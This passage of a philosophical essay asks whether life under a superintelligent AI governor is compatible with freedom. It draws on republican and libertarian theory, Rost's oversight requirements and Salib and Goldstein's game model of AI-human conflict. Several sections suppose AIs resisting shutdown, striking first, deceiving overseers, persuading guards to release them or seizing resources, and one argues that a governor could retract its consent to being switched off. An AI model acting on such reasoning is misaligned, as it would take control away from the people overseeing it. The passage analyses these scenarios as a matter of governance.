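Yudkowsky had rejected this kind of argument 22 years earlier, in the message that called the Sysop a prediction. He thought people fear minds in general because their ancestors dealt only with evolved ones. In his view, a human with absolute power might well boss everyone about, but a machine could have no wish to, and its motives could then protect people as reliably as a physical impossibility. He wrote that if it has no interest in your sex life, your "midnight assignations" might as well take place too far away for light to reach the solar system.

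Yudkowsky compared the Sysop with a "Unix" scenario suggested by Gordon Worley, the critic who would rather be free than safe in a cage. Unix is a family of computer operating systems in which an account called "root" has complete control. In Worley's scenario, root is not conscious. Matter follows a rule that nobody can hurt anyone without their consent, just as it follows the rule that nothing travels faster than light. Yudkowsky considered this less plausible than the Sysop but easier for people to accept. He also imagined a superintelligence that had quietly changed the laws of physics long ago to produce the same effect. He asked what difference it made, except to human psychology, which of these stopped the knife.

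Under Pettit's definition it makes a large difference, because only an agent can dominate. Hamilton reports that the philosophers Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram have used this point to argue that government by algorithm could reduce domination, since an algorithm has no will of its own and leaves officials with less discretion. They add that an algorithm may merely carry out the will of its creators, so the people it affects need some control over those who run it. Similarly, under the Unix rule, anyone who still has the password to the root account is everyone's master, although without such a person nobody could correct a mistake.

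Suppose two parks open their gates at seven every morning. A clock opens one gate, and a keeper who has never been late opens the other. The clock may break, but only the keeper can decide to shut out a particular visitor, or make her wait until she apologises for something she said. Unlike a clock, a mind can use its power selectively, in response to who people are and what they do, and for purposes other than the one it was given. So visitors may have reason to flatter the keeper, but never the clock. If praise, insults and bribes could never affect the keeper's habits, visitors would have no more reason to flatter him than to flatter the clock, and Yudkowsky would be right about him.

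Pettit might even agree. He usually insists that a check on power must come from outside the powerful person, but Simpson notes an exception for inner checks that disable someone, as a phobia does. A landlord terrified of dogs can't walk in on a tenant who keeps one, even if he wants to, whereas a kind landlord could but chooses not to. Lovett and Pettit (2019) say in *Preserving Republican Freedom* that a firm resolution to refrain would not be enough. The dispute with Yudkowsky therefore depends on whether a machine's motives are more like the phobia or the kindness. A governor able to rewrite its own code could remove either one if it wanted to, so its design would also have to prevent it from wanting to, and nobody can yet show that any AI system's design does this.

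Yudkowsky's comparison with physical law is also weak because protecting consent requires judgement. A law of physics that stopped blades from entering skin would stop surgeons too. The rule he described contains the word "consent", so whatever applies it has to decide whether Martin's wish in January outweighs his wish in March, and whether the man who handed his savings to a swindler agreed to lose them. Two honest judges could disagree about both questions. Even a governor that always wanted to respect consent would have discretion over what consent meant, and it might change its interpretation as it learned more. The comparison works for simple protections, such as a ban on nuclear explosions, but not for those that need judgement, which a mindless rule couldn't provide.

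### Six requirements for an AI authority

Courts also interpret vague words, but people don't usually feel enslaved by a court if they can appeal, vote for a different law or have a corrupt judge removed. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) asks whether checks like these could work on a superintelligence. He draws six requirements from political theory and AI safety research and applies them to existing institutions, then to an imagined superintelligence with much milder authority than a governor. It has a limited job, such as monitoring compliance with a treaty. Human governments keep all their other powers, can suspend or dissolve the system, and must renew its mandate periodically. Rost also assumes that the system at least tries to do what they ask.

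| Requirement | Existing example | Problem with a superintelligence | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | A Wisconsin court let judges consult a secret sentencing algorithm, with warnings about its limits | Citizens can't follow its reasons even when they can see them | Structural, needs new theory |
| Accountability | Central bankers publish minutes, testify to legislators and can lose their posts | Overseers can't assess its explanations, and it may evade sanctions | Depends on technical progress |
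| Corrigibility, or accepting correction and shutdown | Roman dictators held emergency power for at most six months | It would have to accept limits it could overcome | Depends on technical progress, though Rost is unsure |
| Non-domination | Member states, a parliament and courts check the European Commission | Its greater ability is itself an uncontrolled power to interfere | Structural, needs new theory |
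| Subsidiarity, or leaving decisions at the lowest level that can handle them | National parliaments can object to proposed European laws | It does almost everything better, so people keep giving it more to do | Structural, better design might help |
| Resilience | Regulators added layers of supervision after the 2008 financial crisis | If it fails, everything that relies on it fails too | Structural, better design might help |

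Rost argues that legitimacy fails because a superintelligence's reasoning might be incomprehensible rather than just opaque. The Wisconsin algorithm was opaque because the company that made it claimed a trade secret, but anyone with access to the formula could have understood it. A superintelligence's reasoning might remain beyond people even if they could inspect every step, in which case better tools for reading its mind would not help. Rost thinks philosophers have no account of what it would mean to justify a decision to people who cannot follow the justification, or to contest the decisions of something that far outperforms them.

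He also argues that people would lose all three checks on a superintelligence at once if they could no longer evaluate it, because they need that ability to judge its reasons, its performance and its abuses of power. By contrast, a central banker who is hard to understand can still lose her job.

This conclusion follows partly from how Rost defines his terms. He calls a gap in ability "radical" once overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough for the usual checks to work, which already implies that the checks fail across a radical gap. To the objection that he has assumed his conclusion, he replies that his requirements give mixed results for existing institutions. That shows that not every institution fails them, but it doesn't show that the gap between a superintelligence and its overseers would always be radical. Whether it would be may depend on the task.

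People already rely on things they don't understand. Few passengers know how a pilot lands in fog, but everyone notices a crash. The philosopher Joseph Raz thought an authority could be legitimate if obeying it helped people do what they already had reason to do. People can judge this from the authority's record. Rost thinks this is the most promising defence of an AI authority, but he worries that a superintelligence could influence the statistics people use to judge it.

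Many of a governor's decisions would concern ordinary events that people could check. If it said that a man had drawn a knife, witnesses could say whether he had, and people could keep their own cameras in case it faked its footage. Claims about prevention are much harder to check. Suppose the governor detained 100 people who it said were about to commit murder, and no murders followed. The result would be the same whether it had been right about all 100 or none of them. People would understand its claim, but the only direct test would be to have it record some predictions without acting on them, which would mean letting someone be killed each time it was right.

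Even if every citizen understood a decision and disagreed with it, they would be no freer unless they could stop it. An off switch that the governor could not disable would give them some control even if they didn't understand its reasoning, much as a client can dismiss a lawyer whose arguments she can't follow. But the client can ask a second lawyer whether the first was any good. The citizens might have nobody to ask, so they could switch the governor off when it was right or leave it running while it deceived them. The premise that people must be able to contest their governor therefore seems sound, but the premise that they must understand its reasoning is too strong, because they only need to understand enough to know when to use the switch.

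### How likely is it?

Some liberals think that negative liberty can explain what is wrong with the slave's position. *The Impossibility of “Freedom as Independence”* (Carter and Shnayderman, 2018) explains that a liberal can count possible as well as actual interference, weighting each possibility by how likely it would be if the person tried to act. A liberal can also look at combinations of actions. The slave might be able to go to market, and to insult his owner, but not to insult his owner and then go to market. Anyone who has to flatter a master has fewer such combinations available. A kind master's mood may also change, or a crueller master may replace him. If interference were extremely unlikely whatever the slave did, these liberals would call him largely free and would see no reason for him to live in fear.

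Matthew Kramer, another critic of Pettit, points out that the risk of someone acquiring arbitrary power can be reduced but never eliminated. Carter and Shnayderman conclude that if the mere possibility made people unfree, nobody would ever be free, because some group might always seize the state. Pettit's theory can at least deal with everyday dangers. A wife could stab her husband in his sleep, but not with impunity, so her power over him is not arbitrary. A governor has no police above it, so the same argument can't show that its power is not arbitrary.

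Simpson also describes Kramer's "gentle giant", who could overpower everyone nearby but spends his days foraging and meditating. Kramer says the giant dominates his neighbours without making them less free. A perfectly reliable governor would be much like the giant, except that it would also stop people from attacking one another.

Lovett and Pettit reply that republicans do care about probability, but want to lower a different probability than liberals do. Let w be the chance that somebody ever wants to interfere with you, and s the chance that he succeeds if he wants to. Liberals try to lower w × s, the chance that someone actually interferes with you, while republicans try to lower s, however small w may be.

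Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a neighbour ever wants to enslave you, and a 1 in 10 chance that he succeeds if he tries, so the overall risk is 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that a governor has only a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of ever wanting to enslave you, but is certain to succeed if it tries. A liberal who looks only at the overall risk would consider the governor 100 times safer than the neighbour. A republican would consider it ten times worse, because nothing protects you if it changes its mind. A liberal would also have to consider that the governor could enslave everyone, while the neighbour could enslave only one person.

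The liberal calculation is only as reliable as its estimate of w, and for a superintelligence that estimate would be little better than a guess. People would know much more about s, because a governor with no rival would almost certainly succeed. Liberals therefore also have a reason to worry about unused power. Kramer himself says that people who want to make oppression less likely should usually try to prevent anyone from accumulating that much power.

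### Three masters and a jogger

Simpson argues that Pettit's standard is impossible to meet even without a superintelligence. Imagine a slave with three masters, each too weak to control him alone, but any two could together. If one master wants to attack and the other two are kind, the slave depends on both of them to stay kind. Simpson thinks the slave is still dominated if all three are kind, because only their decision not to join forces against him protects him.

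Everyone has neighbours who could gang up on them in this way. He gives the example of a Dalit, a member of India's lowest caste group, who draws water from a well that his village once reserved for higher castes. Even if every villager now believes he is their equal, only that belief protects him.

Pettit can't simply deny that unorganised groups have power, because his own theory relies on it. He holds that citizens control the state partly because they could rise up together if it ignored them. But if they have the power to resist a government, Simpson argues, they also have the power to attack any one person. The philosopher Niko Kolodny suggested a test that would avoid this result, which is to consider what one person could do while everyone else's intentions stay the same. By that test, no single kind master dominates the slave. Simpson objects that, by the same test, citizens would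 have no power to revolt, since no single citizen can carry out a revolution. Similarly, holidaymakers on a beach may be able to rescue a swimmer by forming a human chain, although none of them could do it alone.

Lovett and Pettit answer with the example of a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two people living nearby could overpower her if they acted together. But even two who wanted to attack her could not do so unless each knew what the other wanted and they had an obvious plan for meeting. In a healthy society, asking around for accomplices would be risky. So Lovett and Pettit say that most pairs are not yet able to attack her and have only the potential to become able. In a segregated American café, by contrast, each white customer knew that the others would help throw out a black customer, so they dominated him even if they let him stay. Citizens can control a government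 in a similar way if they all know that others will back a protest against abuse.

This answer works well for the jogger but less well for the slave, because three masters in one house could easily agree to act together, as Lovett and Pettit more or less concede. They say that the slave has reason to fear his masters, but that he fears their becoming able to dominate him, a distinction that may not reassure him much.

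Simpson concludes that nobody can be free unless other people have enough civic virtue to leave them alone. A defender of the governor could then ask why the governor's virtue shouldn't count too. One reason is that a mob forms only if many people go wrong at once, whereas the governor could become a threat just by changing its mind. Lovett and Pettit's answer to Simpson strengthens this reason, because the governor wouldn't need to find accomplices or a place to meet them.

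A governor would also change Simpson's dilemma. By preventing all violence, it would stop any group from attacking the man at the well, but it would also stop any group from overthrowing the governor, so people would have no protection from their ruler. Simpson remarks that people can't protect one another without exercising their wills, but that machines might be able to protect people without exercising a will. That would require something like Worley's mindless rule.

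Kolodny thinks the real wrong in having a master is being a social inferior, which is different from being unfree. According to Lovett and Pettit, he also thinks that a firm disposition not to use one's power is enough to avoid subordination. They reply only that such a disposition is not enough to avoid domination. If Kolodny is right, a governor firmly disposed to leave people alone might not make them its inferiors, and they could still be one another's equals. This is probably the most hopeful view of life under a kind governor, but people would be just as helpless if the governor changed.

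### If the governor is somebody

Sparrow ends his discussion of fixed motives by noting "a profound tension between AI's freedom and our own." The tension is real only if the governing AI has interests, meaning that things can go well or badly for it, because otherwise fixing its motives can't harm it. If it does have interests, the rule against coercion should protect it too.

Giving a new mind its first motives probably isn't coercion. There is nobody to force or threaten until the programmers have finished, and an AI that has always been content to serve is no worse off than it was before. A rule against coercion therefore seems to allow people to make contented servants, which is a reason to doubt that the rule is enough. Nozick's ban on imagining people who want above all to be slaves comes from the same doubt.

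Changing an existing mind is different. Suppose that after ten years the governor wants to revise its motives, and its makers retrain it so that it no longer wants to. They have used force on it, much as a church does when it converts a man back after he loses his faith. Any agreement it gave when they switched it on is worth little more than the planted memory of consent in Bradbury's artificial companion, because they wrote that agreement into it.

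Pettit's conditions also apply to the makers. If they can retrain or delete the AI whenever they like, they dominate it, however kind they are. Hamilton explains that, for republicans, a weaker party is free only if it has some power over the stronger one. People can arrange this among themselves through laws and votes because none of them is much stronger than all the rest. Between people and a superintelligence, whichever side had reliable control would be the other's master. Sparrow's proposal to reconsider the research would avoid both outcomes, but it would also give up whatever good a superintelligence might have done.

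An anarchist objection to controlling AI at all starts by comparing it to a child. Adults have often beaten children into obedience for fear of what they might become, and they could treat a new kind of mind the same way. Techniques that stop an AI from reconsidering its values might also work on people. Employers would have an obvious reason to use them on the guards of a very persuasive AI, to keep it from ever talking the guards into letting it out. The anarchist alternative is to make the world hard for anyone to seize by sharing knowledge widely, watching for secret concentrations of power, and keeping so many people able to resist that even a very clever mind would rather cooperate than fight.

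A father who teaches his son not to hit people hasn't enslaved him, partly because the boy will grow up, question the lesson and leave home. The comparison with a governor is limited, because a governor that can question its lesson gives people no guarantee against it, and one that can't has less freedom than the boy. The anarchist alternative works only if resistance could succeed, but a governor is by definition a system that nobody can stop, so the alternative amounts to a proposal to make sure there is never a governor.

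If the governor counted itself among those whom nobody may coerce, trying to switch it off would be an attack, and it could defend itself under the rule. Its designers could exclude it from that protection or ask it to agree in advance to be shut down. Nozick would hold it to that agreement if its consent was real, but Rothbard would call the agreement a mere promise that nobody may enforce, so the governor could take it back when people tried to shut it down.

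## Many enforcers and contracts in place of one authority

Many libertarians would rather have numerous AI systems that keep one another in check than a single governor, and would let people settle most of their conflicts by contract. Without a governor, nobody would have to worry about switching one off. Each system would still have some power over people, but someone who disliked one could turn to another. However, contracts need an enforcer, and enforcers may fight, merge or submit to the strongest among them.

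### A superintelligence without a goal

Peterson, Miller and Duettmann argue in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* that civilisation is already a superintelligence. They repeat a thought experiment that the computer scientist Mark Miller and the engineer Eric Drexler published in 1988. Suppose you could seal anything in a box, pass problems in through a window and offer rewards for solving them. A box of algae and fish could turn light into chemical energy and do little else. A box with an intelligent person inside would solve more kinds of problem, and one with an industrial society inside would solve vastly more. By this test, civilisation is far more intelligent than anyone in it, and some of its intelligence already comes from machines.

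Peterson and colleagues think civilisation has a "tropism", a tendency to grow in a certain direction, as a plant grows towards light, even though nobody gave it a goal. People make a voluntary exchange only if they expect to gain from it, so a society that runs mostly on such exchanges tends, imperfectly, to change in ways that make some people better off and nobody worse off.

They use this to criticise plans for a single superintelligence with the right goal. If designers could control the first such system well enough to choose its goal, they could presumably also stop it from seizing power. The designers should then release many copies of the technology at once, to different owners with different purposes, so that none could dominate. Nobody would have to work out what humanity really wants. This is a good reply to designers who have that much control and want to share it, but it gives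 no protection if they want to keep it.

One critic replied that voluntary interaction had benefited people but not orangutans, who are poor at taking part in human society. Superintelligent AIs might similarly push people aside without breaking any rule, as Soares's critic also feared. People also sometimes agree to trades that are bad for them. The first critic thought that anyone who could reliably tell good trades from bad ones would already have solved most of the problem that voluntary exchange was supposed to avoid.

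Peterson and colleagues accept part of this. They expect human skills to lose most of their economic value eventually, while owners of capital grow rich. They therefore support Drexler's proposal for an "Inheritance Day", on which everyone alive would receive an equal, tradeable share of the unclaimed resources of space. This resembles Yudkowsky's division of the solar system, but Peterson and colleagues would hold most of each share in trust and release it gradually, to protect people from foolish early sales. The trustees would overrule adults for their own good, as a guardian does under a Werewolf Contract, but without those adults having signed a contract allowing it.

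### Watchers that watch each other

An AI that can break into any computer doesn't need anyone's consent, so the approach depends on computers that nobody can break into. Peterson and colleagues favour a technique from the 1960s called capability-based security, in which a program can use only the files and devices that someone has given it a key to. If engineers can prove mathematically that such a system has no gaps, the proof holds however clever the attacker is. Their best example is seL4, a small operating-system core that has such a proof and survived a staged attack that no other software had withstood.

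The proof assumes that the chips match their design, but a manufacturer could have built in a backdoor. Buyers may also not want the system, since Peterson and colleagues think a security method costing even 3 per cent more is unlikely to spread widely. They also doubt that a confined AI could talk its keepers into releasing it, but the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues make that doubt harder to rely on.

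Peterson and colleagues propose defending against physical weapons with an "active shield", another of Drexler's ideas. A network of automatic watchers would look for attacks and inspect one another, and would show people what they detected only if it met criteria agreed in advance. If one watcher malfunctioned, the others would immediately act against it. The shield would leave people more privacy than an ordinary surveillance state, but Peterson and colleagues say it would maintain "an effective monopoly of force". It would therefore be a single enforcer made of many parts, much like the network of agencies that Nozick counted as one judicial system.

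Dividing the shield into parts could still make it much less likely to go wrong. Suppose it has five watchers, each with a 10 per cent chance of going wrong, and three must agree before it acts. If they go wrong independently, the chance that at least three do so is less than 1 per cent. If all five run the same software and share its faults, the chance is 10 per cent, the same as with one watcher.

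The shield also has to start everywhere at once. A country that finished its part early could use the same technology to attack, and even a country that didn't want a war might strike first because it feared another would. Peterson and colleagues admit they have no simple answer.

Ethereum, a shared ledger that many independent computers keep in agreement, provides a small example of enforcement without a central authority. Hackers exploited a fault in The DAO, an investment fund that existed only as a program on the ledger, and took about $60 million. Ethereum's principle was supposed to be that "code is law", so the hackers had arguably broken no rule. The participants responded by adopting a new version of the ledger in which the money had never moved. Peterson and colleagues call this a terrible precedent. The victims got their money back, but the response also showed that enough participants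 acting together could cancel anyone's property.

### Ten neighbours and a party

Most conflicts between neighbours involve noise, smoke or shade, which a network built to stop weapons does little to resolve. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining cost nothing, people would reach an efficient result whoever initially held the legal right. In practice, finding everyone affected and agreeing on terms usually costs more than resolving the nuisance is worth. Séb Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) suggests that personal AI agents could negotiate over such harms on people's behalf. Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever*, also expect AI to make bargaining cheaper, by checking quality, detecting fraud and monitoring whether people keep their promises.

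Suppose Martin wants to hold a loud party that is worth $300 to him, and each of his ten neighbours would pay $20 to avoid the noise.

| Who has the right at the start | Cost of dealing with each neighbour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The neighbours, to quiet | $15 | No party, because payments and bargaining would cost Martin $350 |
| The neighbours, to quiet | 10 cents | A party, with each neighbour receiving at least $20 and Martin keeping up to $99 of its value |
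| Martin, to make noise | Either | A party, with nothing for the neighbours, who would pay at most $200 to stop it |

Coase's argument implies that if bargaining is easy, the party will go ahead whoever has the right. But the neighbours are at least $200 better off if the right is theirs, so it matters to them who gets it. The agents can't settle this by bargaining, because they need to know who is entitled to what before anyone can make an offer. As with the smoke from the factory, somebody has to decide whether noise crossing a fence is an invasion.

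The result also depends on what people can afford. If Martin has the right and one neighbour is so ill that the noise would be agony, she might give everything she has to stop it. But if that is only $30, the neighbours can offer only $210 between them, and the party goes ahead.

Low costs don't prevent people from holding out either. If the right belongs to the neighbours and nine accept $20, the tenth can demand up to $119 before Martin gives up. If two of them each demand $100, the total comes to $360 and there is no party, although everyone could have gained from one. Agents might make this worse, because they could haggle indefinitely. A court could impose a fair price, but then the neighbours would not be consenting to the deal, which was Childs's complaint about Nozick's compensation.

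Finally, someone has to make Martin keep his word. Suppose he promised to turn the music off at midnight and is still playing it at one. If his agent left a $200 deposit with a neutral company, the neighbours' agents can collect it without anyone using force against him. Rothbard would have approved of that. But a stranger who parks outside with a loudspeaker has made no promise and left no deposit. If he ignores every offer, the neighbours need somebody with the power to make him leave.

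### When there is nowhere else to go

Suppose the company that makes Martin's agent won't let it arrange parties after ten o'clock. According to a 2025 paper on democratising alignment, limits built into an AI do not coerce users who can go elsewhere. That seems right here, because Martin is no worse off than if the company didn't exist, and he can hire an agent from a competitor.

If one company made every agent, and the neighbours dealt with people only through agents, the same limit would end late parties throughout the city, like a noise law that nobody had voted for. A strict libertarian could answer that the company still coerces nobody, because it is only declining to do business, like the owner of the only spring in Hayek's oasis.

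This answer doesn't work for a governor that forbids rivals, as Tegmark's AI does. If Martin tried to build his own agent from parts he owned and the governor stopped him, it would be interfering with him as negative liberty defines interference. The governor couldn't then defend its refusal to arrange his party by saying he was free to find help elsewhere. With only one provider, every limit on what it will do for people needs the kind of justification we normally ask of a law.

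Having several providers is not always enough. Ten companies might all build their agents on the same model, with the same limits. Martin's agent might also have learned so much about his affairs over ten years that a new one would be nearly useless until it caught up.

### Property for AIs

All these agents work for people. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), by the law professor and philosopher who wrote *Liberalism Forever*, instead considers AIs that have their own goals and are roughly as capable as people. Under present law, such an AI would be property, and its owner could delete or retrain it whenever it pursued the wrong goal. An AI that understood this would have a reason to strike first, and people, knowing that, would have a reason to strike before it did.

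The model treats the conflict as a game between two players, AIs and people. Attacks by people include shutting down or retraining the AIs, and attacks by AIs include anything that permanently takes power away from people. The model depends on how the payoffs compare, not on their exact values.

| | People attack | People leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, people 0 |
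| **AIs leave people alone** | AIs 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does. An attacker gets 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side also attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side stays peaceful. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each.

A law against deleting AIs could solve this only if an attack on a peaceful opponent brought enough to satisfy both sides. If the law guaranteed an obedient AI 1,500 and left its owner 3,500, the AI would prefer obeying to fighting, and the owner would prefer using the AI to leaving it alone. But the AI needs more than 1,000 to obey and people need more than 3,000 to accept the arrangement, so no division would work if the attack brought only 3,999. The AI might also doubt that people would keep honouring a right that cost them money.

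Salib and Goldstein would therefore give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them. Suppose a seller values some good at 1, a buyer values it at 6, and they agree on a price of 3. Without courts, each does best by cheating, so they don't trade. If courts enforce the contract, each gets 3, and they can trade again the next day. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained from a surprise attack. These trades create wealth, while a right against deletion only moves it from people to AIs.

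Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, or counting later gains for less, and suggest that including it would generally just require more trades. In their own model, more trades aren't always enough. If each trade had a 0.1 per cent chance of being the last, all expected future trade would be worth 3 ÷ 0.001, or 3,000, however long the two sides were willing to continue, and an attack would still be worth more. Trade is worth more only if the chance of its ending is below 0.06 per cent each time.

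Even then, war remains possible, because each side should trade if it expects the other to trade but attack if it expects an attack. Salib and Goldstein think granting AIs rights early would help by showing them that people intend to cooperate.

They would not give AIs every right that people have, because they think rights to privacy, self-improvement and self-copying would make people less safe. But if the non-coercion rule protected AIs, stopping one from copying itself onto a computer it had bought would need further justification, since the AI would not be attacking anyone by doing so.

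Assadi argued in 2026 that AIs that relied on property would protect it. An AI that owned a data centre would certainly want courts to protect data centres, but it needs only its own property to be safe, and perhaps that of its trading partners. European colonists kept careful registers of the land they sold to one another while they took it from the people who already lived there. AIs could likewise maintain excellent property law among themselves while ignoring human claims.

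### What the stronger side still needs

Whether AIs would bother with human claims depends largely on what people could offer them. People might have something to sell even if AIs became better at every job. In Salib and Goldstein's example, Alice is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Betty takes an hour and charges $300. Alice still hires Betty, because doing the taxes herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. Similarly, an AI whose main goal was to discover prime numbers might pay people to look after its servers so that it could use all its computing power on primes.

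This works if the AI is short of computer chips, since people don't need advanced chips to live. If it is short of energy instead, it competes with people for something they need to survive, and Salib and Goldstein accept that its incentive would then be to take the power supply and let people starve.

The destruction a war would cause gives a strong AI another reason for restraint. If a war would destroy 20 per cent of everything and each side had an even chance of winning the rest, each could expect 40 per cent from fighting. Both would do better under any peaceful division that gave each of them more than 40 per cent. If the AI instead had a 99 per cent chance of winning and a war would destroy only 1 per cent, it could expect about 98 per cent from fighting. A peace treaty could still benefit both sides, but it would leave people with 2 per cent at most.

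People might sign that treaty without the AI making a threat, because they would know what would happen if they refused. Judged against a moral baseline, this is much like handing a wallet to a robber who doesn't need to mention his gun. A world can therefore be peaceful and full of contracts even though one side has taken nearly everything because it is stronger.

Salib and Goldstein concede that an arbitrarily powerful AI would have no reason to cooperate, because it could win a conflict with little loss and would need nothing that people could sell. They think this would be true only of an extraordinarily powerful AI. They may be right, but a governor is supposed to be that powerful. Their argument therefore offers a way to keep the peace with weaker AIs, but it doesn't protect people once one of those AIs has become a governor.

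### Markets with a government

*Liberalism Forever* defends markets that democratic governments regulate and tax, even in a distant future with superhuman AIs and settlements in space. Goldstein and Salib draw a parallel between Karl Marx and people who expect AI to require entirely new institutions. Marx saw real dangers in industrial capitalism and predicted a crisis, but wages rose, and elected governments built welfare states.

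A government like this can deal with problems that contracts leave unsolved. It can decide who has the right to quiet, tax Martin to build a sound barrier without asking every neighbour to agree, and support people who have nothing left to sell. Its promises to them are also easier to believe. A rich minority that fears a revolution may offer to share its wealth and then stop once the danger passes, but if it gives everyone the vote instead, the majority can keep taxing the rich. For this to work, voters need to notice that things are going badly, even if they don't understand economics, and be able to remove whoever is in charge, which Sparrow thinks people could not do to a superintelligence.

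If each AI had a vote, anyone with enough computers could break this system by creating millions of loyal voters. Goldstein and Salib suggest remedies such as denying the vote to AIs that merely serve a particular person, capping the share of votes that AIs can cast, or limiting how often AIs may copy themselves. They would put such rules in a constitution, where an ordinary majority couldn't change them.

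They also disagree with Peterson and colleagues about space, arguing that dividing it equally among everybody would leave the pieces too scattered to use, and that medium-sized holdings work best, even if whoever arrives first gets to keep them. But they expect the cost of bargaining to become very low. If it does, people could easily combine their small shares, which makes this objection to Inheritance Day much weaker.

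A strict libertarian would object that all this involves coercion, since the outvoted minority pays taxes it never agreed to. Goldstein and Salib judge institutions by their results, so for them coercion is a drawback to weigh against the benefits, and I think the example of the ill neighbour with $30 shows why it can be worth accepting. Their argument about power is weaker. They say that if one company came to own all the AI workers, voters could tax it heavily or take it over. This works only if the police obey the voters, and by then the company might also be supplying the police.

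### Whether many can stay many

Goldstein and Salib doubt that any one institution would come to dominate the world, and point out that none ever has. That precedent may not hold, because every past ruler needed soldiers and officials who could refuse to obey, and a ruler with an army of machines might not need them.

Nozick expected competing protection agencies to end in a single system, and Yudkowsky's deck-of-cards argument supports the same conclusion. Both arguments weaken if defence is much easier than attack, or if the other enforcers unite against any attacker. Neither condition will help if one enforcer becomes stronger than all the rest combined, which it could do without attacking anyone.

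Suppose 11 AI protection companies start out the same size. Ten of them double in size every two years, and the other doubles every year because its AI is better at improving itself. After ten years the fast one is more than three times as large as the other ten put together. It has only sold good protection to willing customers, so under a non-coercion rule nobody may stop it from growing. If it then starts using force on people, nobody will be strong enough to stop it.

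For this reason, I don't think plural enforcement is likely to be stable if it rests only on contracts and the non-coercion rule. It might last a long time if somebody limited how large any one enforcer could grow. For example, a government could break up the fast company after five years, when the other ten together were still nearly twice its size. The United States broke up Standard Oil, and Goldstein and Salib approve of doing the same again. But a strict libertarian would have to call such a breakup aggression, because the company had coerced nobody.

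The government would also have to be stronger than any company it might need to break up, so people would still depend on one authority. They could vote it out, but that would protect them only as long as the machines that did its policing accepted the result.
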